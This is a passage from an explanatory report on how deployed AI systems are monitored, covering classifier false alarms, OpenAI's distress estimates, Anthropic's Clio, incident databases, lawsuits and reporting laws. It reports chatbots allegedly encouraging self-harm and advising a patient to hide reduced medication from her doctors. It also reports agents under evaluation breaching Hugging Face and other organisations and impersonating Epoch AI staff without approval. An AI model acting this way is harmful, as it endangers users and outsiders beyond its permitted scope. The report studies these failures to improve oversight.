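Evaluators need random samples of real conversations to detect usage drift. A fixed set of questions can't detect it, because the questions never change, while the samples show both what people ask and how the system answers. However, detecting rare failures requires enormous samples, and a conversation may leave out the fact that makes an answer dangerous, such as a patient's failing kidneys.

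### When most alarms are false

To find rare events without reading every conversation, companies use a classifier, a program that flags suspicious conversations for people to review. As with the judges of red-team attacks, most of the flags can be wrong even if the classifier is very accurate. The share of flags that are correct is:

(s × t) / [s × t + f × (1 − t)]

Here, t is the share of conversations that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier flags, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it flags.

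Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it will find 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be correct. A company that reported the share of flagged conversations as the share of dangerous ones would overstate it by a factor of about 100.

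A second check helps a lot. If another classifier with the same accuracy examined only the flagged conversations, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 90 dangerous conversations and 100 harmless ones would remain, few enough for a small team to read them all. In practice, the two classifiers would probably misclassify some of the same conversations, so more false alarms would get through.

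Missed cases are harder to count. In this example, the classifier leaves almost 990,000 conversations unflagged, and five of them are dangerous. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the unflagged conversations at random would almost certainly find none of the five. Evaluators can instead test the classifier on conversations they already know are dangerous, though these may be easier to recognise than the ones it misses in real use.

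Companies can make a classifier more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that some content had got past its blocks, usually because a classifier had underestimated the content's severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. The right setting depends on what happens after the classifier flags something. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but sending the police to their home could do a lot.

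### How many users are in distress?

The best-known figures from this kind of monitoring are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October 2025.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

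For suicide, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The groups overlap because one person can show several signs. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% is about 560,000.

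OpenAI made the estimates by defining each problem in detail, checking the definitions with outside clinicians and looking for matching conversations in ChatGPT's traffic. It called the figures an initial analysis and acknowledged that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. The post doesn't give the system's error rates, which could make a large difference. If the system caught 90% of users with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, a measured rate of 0.15% would mean a true rate of about 0.06%. If it wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, the true rate would be about 0.16%.

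Even a perfect count would show how many people are at risk, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and some may have received good advice from it. OpenAI estimated that updates to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory answers in real conversations by 65% for suicide and self-harm and for psychosis and mania, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the main update to 3 October. The post with these estimates gives no starting rate for real conversations, so readers can't work out how many people still got a bad answer.

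Judging the answers is difficult, and clinicians rating whether they were desirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. On a test of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model's answers met OpenAI's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. These conversations, like OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, were unusually hard cases, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

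The company also warned that later estimates may not be comparable, because its definitions, methods and users' behaviour will change. If OpenAI later reports that 0.10% of users show signs of suicidal planning, readers will need to know whether it used the same definition and detection system before they conclude that the share has fallen.

### Finding patterns without reading the conversations

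Anthropic's Clio searches conversations for patterns that nobody has specified in advance, whereas a classifier finds only what it was built to detect (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). One model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system then groups similar summaries, and another model gives each group a title and description. Analysts browse the groups without seeing the conversations. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio put them in the right broad categories 94% of the time. The researchers estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49.

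Clio found a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines. Each request might have looked harmless alone, but the pattern across accounts was suspicious, and Anthropic banned the accounts. The company also uses Clio to check its classifiers, by looking for groups of harmless conversations they often flag and dangerous ones they miss.

The same protections make Clio much better at finding common problems than rare ones. It discards any group that comes from only a few accounts, because the group's description might identify someone. A man asking what he could eat instead of salt would probably go unnoticed in a large group about diet, and a group containing only him would be deleted. The published analysis also left out business customers and people who use Claude through the API.

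Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, concluded from experiments on a local copy of the system that summaries of this kind can reveal private information about individuals despite the protections. When Anthropic opened the system to some outside researchers in August 2026, it reported that independent auditors could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues don't think the audit rules out the risk.

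People who fear that a company is reading their conversations may also stop asking about suicide or abuse, or move to a service with less monitoring. The measured rate of distress would then fall even though nobody was better off. Companies can reduce this risk by collecting only the data they need, deleting it on a schedule and telling users what they do with it.

### Staged releases and alarm thresholds

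In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small random group of users while the rest keep the old one, and expands the group if nothing goes wrong. This is the cleanest way to detect model drift because both groups use the system at the same time and the same judge grades the answers they receive, so changes in use or measurement affect both groups equally.

A small group, however, produces evidence slowly. Suppose the chatbot has a million conversations a day and 1% of them go to the new version. If the new version doubles the rate of dangerous answers from 3 to 6 per 100,000, the company will need roughly 300,000 conversations with it, or about a month, to have an 80% chance of noticing. Most companies would find that too slow, but they can shorten the wait by also tracking more common warning signs, such as answers that give a dose without asking the patient's age.

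After a full release, the company has to decide how many dangerous answers in a day should raise an alarm. Suppose it grades 100,000 conversations a day and normally finds three dangerous answers on average. An alarm set at six would go off by chance about once every 12 days, and staff might learn to ignore it. An alarm set at nine would go off by chance less than once in eight months, but if the true rate doubled, it would take about a week on average to go off. The best threshold depends on how bad the failure is, since a week's delay matters much more when answers recommend fatal doses than when they are rude.

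Few of these choices have accepted standards. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with more than 250 participants for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Participants wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds that trigger a review or a correction. They also asked how often to monitor, who should do it, what to do after finding an anomaly, and who could act on the problem. A company would do well to settle that last question before it sets an alarm. The report collects problems and opinions and doesn't test any solutions, so a company can't learn from it which threshold to use.

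### Models that nobody can monitor centrally

All of these methods except rerunning fixed tests require access to the conversations. Rao and colleagues report that when one company builds a product on another's model, contracts and privacy law can prevent the two from sharing activity logs.

Open-weight models may have no central record, because anyone can run or alter a copy without the developer knowing. Even well-meaning changes can be risky. Kaplan cites research in which extra training on entirely harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A developer's test results therefore apply only to the version it tested.

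One advantage of downloading a model is that it stays the same until the pharmacy replaces the file, so no provider can change it overnight. The pharmacy can rerun its tests before every update and sample its own customers' conversations. But it has to do all the monitoring itself, and other users of the same model may never learn what it finds.

Outsiders can test popular modified versions of an open-weight model and study what people publish with them, as researchers did when they counted Grok's public images. But they can't count private conversations or estimate a harm rate for all users. The developer also can't undo a bad release. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o for all its users in about a day, but a developer that finds a similar fault in an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch.

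## What do incident reports and lawsuits show that tests do not?

Incident reports and lawsuits show how AI systems have hurt people, including some who never used them. In 2025, for example, a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police came and handcuffed the student. A test of the detector would have recorded one false alarm. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the error ordinary and attribute the severe outcome to a procedure that didn't require anyone to check the alarm before armed police responded.

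Evaluators can learn from incident reports and lawsuits what to test next, but not how often a harm occurs, because most incident records start with a news story and every lawsuit needs somebody willing to sue.

### How a case gets into a database

Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide whether AI was involved enough to include them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, this process gives higher-quality records, but it is slow, and the database favours English-language media and conspicuous events.

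The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects reports of AI harm from the news automatically. Its monitor uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then classify events that mention AI as *incidents* if AI directly or indirectly led to harm, or as *hazards* if it plausibly could. Another model uses the top three articles about each event to label the kind of harm, its severity and the people affected. The OECD doesn't verify the stories independently.

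This method finds many more cases than the AIID's, but some entries are odd. On the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, six of the nine entries dated 2 December 2026 were hazards. One was a warning from Elon Musk that AI could wipe out humanity, and the monitor listed the harm as death and the people affected as the general public. Another mentioned an AI-assisted attack that had disrupted British welfare and pension services, but the monitor classed it as a hazard because the article was mainly about a minister's advice on future attacks. A newly filed lawsuit over an allegedly copied product database counted as an incident, although the harm was only alleged. The monitor's total of about 19,565 incidents and hazards is therefore not a count of people hurt, or even of established harms.

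### Who appears as harmed

Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 reported incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. For each one, they recorded the main harm to the child and the main thing that went wrong. The largest group, with 475 incidents, involved harm to the child's dignity and how others saw them, including 316 cases of sexualisation. Psychological harm came next, with 409.

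Many of these children had never used the system. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude pictures of female classmates from ordinary photographs. As in the Grok case, checking users' ages would not have protected the girls in the pictures.

| What mainly went wrong | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, such as an unsuitable setting, weak governance or a design that encourages overreliance | 779 | 59% |
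| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that model tests alone cannot anticipate the harms most often documented for children. The individual cases support this better than the table does, because two people who coded the same incidents had an agreement score of only 0.67 on what went wrong. That is the minimum usually accepted for even tentative conclusions, and the researchers call these findings provisional.

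The boundary between deployment and model behaviour is also debatable. In one incident in the deployment group, a Snapchat chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A developer could have tested for that before release. Journalists may notice the lack of a proper age check in an app more easily than a fault in its model, which would make deployment failures look more common than they are.

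News coverage is skewed towards sudden, dramatic harms and famous companies. A child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may never appear in the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, Google's parent. But according to the study, incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI's products are more dangerous than a smaller competitor's.

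### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

The number of reported incidents is rising. Stanford HAI counts 362 incidents in the AIID for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly figure to that point. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AIID added 108 entries in the three months to January 2026. The database added 148 from May to July, and by mid-November its newest entry was number 1,828, which was 210 higher than at the July cut-off.

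Three things can raise such a count:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. Assuming the database caught the same share of harms in both years, harm per use fell by about 22% if AI use doubled (1.55 / 2 = 0.78), but rose by about 29% if use grew by only 20% (1.55 / 1.2 = 1.29). Nobody has a reliable figure for total AI use, so we can't tell from the count whether harm per use rose or fell.

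The share of harms that gets recorded also changes. When the press takes more interest in AI, the same number of accidents can produce more stories. The OECD says that incidents and hazards have fallen as a proportion of all AI news, which suggests that some of the increase in reported incidents comes from greater coverage. But that proportion doesn't give a harm rate either, because a surge of articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower it even if the number of harms stayed the same.

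Editors can create an apparent trend in an incident database by searching for cases. While following reports of manipulated videos in Kosovo's election, Daniel Atherton of the AIID decided to look for earlier cases that the foreign press had missed. About 15 of the 148 entries added from May to July concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country. Old cases also enter the database when somebody finds them, and the same batch included a wrongful arrest from 2021. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes correcting the counts for reporting delays and for swings in public attention, which it measures with Google searches.

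Surveys don't depend on journalists. In one that Stanford HAI conducted with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Organisations still have to notice an incident and be willing to mention it, but the survey doesn't suggest that many more of them had incidents in 2025.

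Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to estimate how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when Americans seek support. The databases were little help. A search of the OECD's monitor found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AIID, the number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two entries that each described a widespread problem.

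The researchers then made their own estimates from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which people sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded harmfully | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went wrong | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds while the risk in each conversation nearly halved. Mengesha and colleagues call this trend "mitigating", with medium confidence. They calculate a 58.6% probability for that label, compared with 9.8% for both use and risk rising.

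The percentages in the last row come from OpenAI's tests, not from incidents. Mengesha and colleagues took the share of bad answers in those tests and applied it to every chatbot. OpenAI had chosen unusually hard conversations for the tests, so the figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably much too high. The improvement may be real, but the incident records hardly affect the result, so they don't independently confirm the improvement.

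For deliberate attacks, even a rough rate is usually impossible to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and most failed attempts go unreported.

### What developers' misuse reports add

Developers can see attempts to misuse a model that never reach the news. Someone who receives a fraudulent text message can't tell which model wrote it, but the company that runs the model may find hundreds of similar requests from the same group of accounts. Anthropic found a network of spam accounts this way.

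Fraud, covert political influence and hacking recur in companies' public accounts of misuse and in the AI Incident Database (AIID). In November 2025, Anthropic published a report on what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. The AIID's entries for mid-2026 include Google's allegation that a group used Gemini to build phishing sites, and reports that users linked to China used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about American AI policy. Evaluators can use such reports to check their threat models against actual misuse. For example, if fraudsters mostly ask for translations and polite business letters, a red team that asks only for obviously criminal messages will miss most of the requests fraudsters make.

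Companies' reports of misuse can't show how common misuse is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, points out that the number of reported cases depends on how much a company invests in detection, and that the criteria for detecting and reporting misuse can change. If a company bans 200 accounts in one quarter and 400 in the next, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators. The company may also have stopped some of those users before they hurt anyone.

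A company also chooses what to publish. It can describe an attack it caught quickly and leave out one that went unnoticed for a year. It can give the number of accounts it banned without saying how many it examined or how many it banned by mistake. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect comprehensive data about incidents on their own systems, but outsiders can't analyse that data or hold them to account while it remains internal.

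### The lawsuits against chatbot companies

People who sue a chatbot company often have the conversation itself, which incident databases lack. Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026) counted at least ten known lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI's developer by the end of 2025. They concerned six adults and four minors, and seven of the ten had died by suicide. By October 2026, OpenAI alone faced dozens of private lawsuits, according to Geo News (2026), as well as suits from several states. The table lists four of the main cases, and all the claims in it are allegations.

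| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | What the companies have said |
|---|---|---|
| Parents of Adam Raine against OpenAI, August 2025 | ChatGPT endorsed their 16-year-old son's thoughts, responded badly as the conversation turned to self-harm, and contributed to his suicide | OpenAI denied responsibility |
| Kentucky against Character.AI, January 2026, with details made public in October | Chatbots insulted users and encouraged self-harm, and at least some of the users were children | Character.AI has said it prioritises users' safety. Google, which licensed its technology, said it played no role in developing the products |
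| Eight US states against OpenAI, October 2026 | ChatGPT encouraged young users to harm themselves, reinforced delusions and helped plan violence, and OpenAI misled the public about its safety | OpenAI did not immediately comment |
| Parents of Bowen Wan against OpenAI, October 2026 | ChatGPT encouraged their daughter to reduce her epilepsy medication, hide this from her doctors and dismiss worrying symptoms | OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT |

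If the allegations are true, the Wan case shows the full path from output to injury, because Wan followed the advice and died of complications of epilepsy. The chatbot also allegedly advised her to hide the plan, and a doctor who knew about it might have stopped her. A test that checked only whether the chatbot's medical facts were correct would miss that advice. Business Standard also describes a suit by a Florida pastor, Scott Winters, who alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking care before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. In both cases the plaintiffs describe reassurance that kept a patient away from a doctor, which developers could test for directly.

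Lawsuits can also show what a company knew. According to The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*, a user emailed Character.AI's help centre in March 2025 to report that a chatbot had become aggressive and told them to harm themselves. Such an email could show that the company had been warned, though not how many other users had the same experience. Evaluators could then ask how long the company took to act on the warning.

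Plaintiffs choose which parts of a conversation to quote and have good reason to choose the worst. It is also unclear who produced the chats in Kentucky's filing. If investigators posing as vulnerable users produced some of them, those chats are red-team results and don't show that the chatbot wrote such things to a child in distress.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Several of the best-known cases involve conversations that went on for weeks or months. Mengesha and colleagues describe news reports of people, often teenagers, who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot before dying by suicide. Most tests are far too short to reveal much about such conversations.

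Longer conversations can be more dangerous for at least three reasons. The simplest is that the chatbot has more chances to fail, as it does when an attacker keeps trying. If the chatbot has an independent 2% chance of answering badly each time a message suggests danger, a user who sends ten such messages has an 18% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

The chatbot's safeguards may also weaken as the conversation continues. Mengesha and colleagues note that some models degrade more than others over long conversations, and that later models are significantly better. If the failure rate in the example had risen to 10% when the user sent those ten messages, the chance of at least one bad answer would be 65%. An evaluator can test for this by placing the same worrying message near the start of some conversations and after hundreds of turns in others, then comparing the answers.

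Harm can also build up even if no single message breaks a rule. Jiao and colleagues make this argument in discussing Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after a months-long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. A judge that grades one answer at a time could pass the whole conversation. To detect the harm, an evaluator would have to check whether the user was sleeping less, seeing fewer friends or relying more on the chatbot than a month earlier.

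These explanations call for different fixes. A developer could retrain a model whose safeguards weaken, but if the problem is dependence, it might have to limit the length of conversations or involve a parent. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats in November 2025.

### Why a lawsuit cannot settle what chatbots do to people in general

Even a complete transcript may not show that a chatbot caused a death. Psychiatrist Joe Simpson, discussing the cases in Psychiatric Times, expects companies to argue that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of a mental illness that arose independently. He compares this to the long debate about whether cannabis causes psychosis or people who are becoming psychotic are more likely to use it. A person becoming depressed may stop talking to friends and start talking to a chatbot, so the conversations would get longer and darker even if the chatbot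 had no effect.

The number of lawsuits doesn't show how much harm chatbots do, because so many people use them. OpenAI estimates that over a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Some of them would die by suicide even if the chatbot made no difference, or if it helped most of the people who confided in it. People whom a chatbot persuaded to call a helpline have no reason to sue. The number of suits also depends on how actively lawyers look for clients, and lawyers are now advertising for such cases.

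A court has to decide whether a company is responsible for a particular person's injury. It could reasonably hold a company liable for one death even if chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause. It could also reject a claim for legal reasons unrelated to what the chatbot did. Courts are considering whether ChatGPT is a defective product or an interactive service that provides information, according to a Reuters report cited by Business Standard. In the suit by Setzer's mother, a federal judge rejected Character.AI's early argument that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output. Character.AI and Google settled that case in January 2026, so there will be no verdict on what the chatbot contributed to his death.

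### When the test causes the incident

Incident records also include harm that evaluators caused. In late October 2026, the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs was evaluating AI agents that tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. There were three events, at least one of which happened without Epoch's approval or any notice from Trajectory. Epoch didn't name the models because it had not independently verified which ones were involved.

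More serious cases had occurred earlier in the year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

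An attack success rate doesn't measure this kind of harm. The people at Hugging Face and Epoch were neither users nor test subjects, and they had no say in how the evaluators isolated the agents. Anyone who tests an agent with hacking skills should work out how the test itself could fail and who outside it would be hurt, just as the pharmacy would for its dose assistant. Evaluators also need a way to stop the test quickly and someone responsible for warning the people affected.

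### Who has to report an incident

As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues had found only three places with laws that require companies to report AI incidents, and the New York law had not yet taken effect.

| Law | Who has to report | What they have to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
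| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |

The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Much of the Article 73 reporting may therefore not begin until then.

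As Mengesha and colleagues describe them, the two American laws would not require OpenAI to report a death like Wan's, because they cover only much larger harms or different kinds of events. They also don't require the reports to be public. The European reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. A researcher will learn little from any of these laws about how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice.

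Drug regulators learn much more from incident reports, even though doctors and patients also fail to report many side effects and a report doesn't prove that the drug was responsible. Health agencies know roughly how many people have received a vaccine, and often their age and sex. As reports accumulated of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, investigators could compare them with the number of young men vaccinated and with how often such men develop the condition anyway. To do the same for a chatbot, a regulator would need to know how many people ask it about their medication, and what happens to similar people who don't.

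Aviation investigators can also examine the flight recorder. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is the conversation log, along with the model version, settings and safeguards in use at the time. The company usually holds most of that, and the physicians in the bromide case had no such record to examine. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI committed companies to giving authorities the chain of events behind a serious incident and a root cause analysis, including the outputs that led to the incident.
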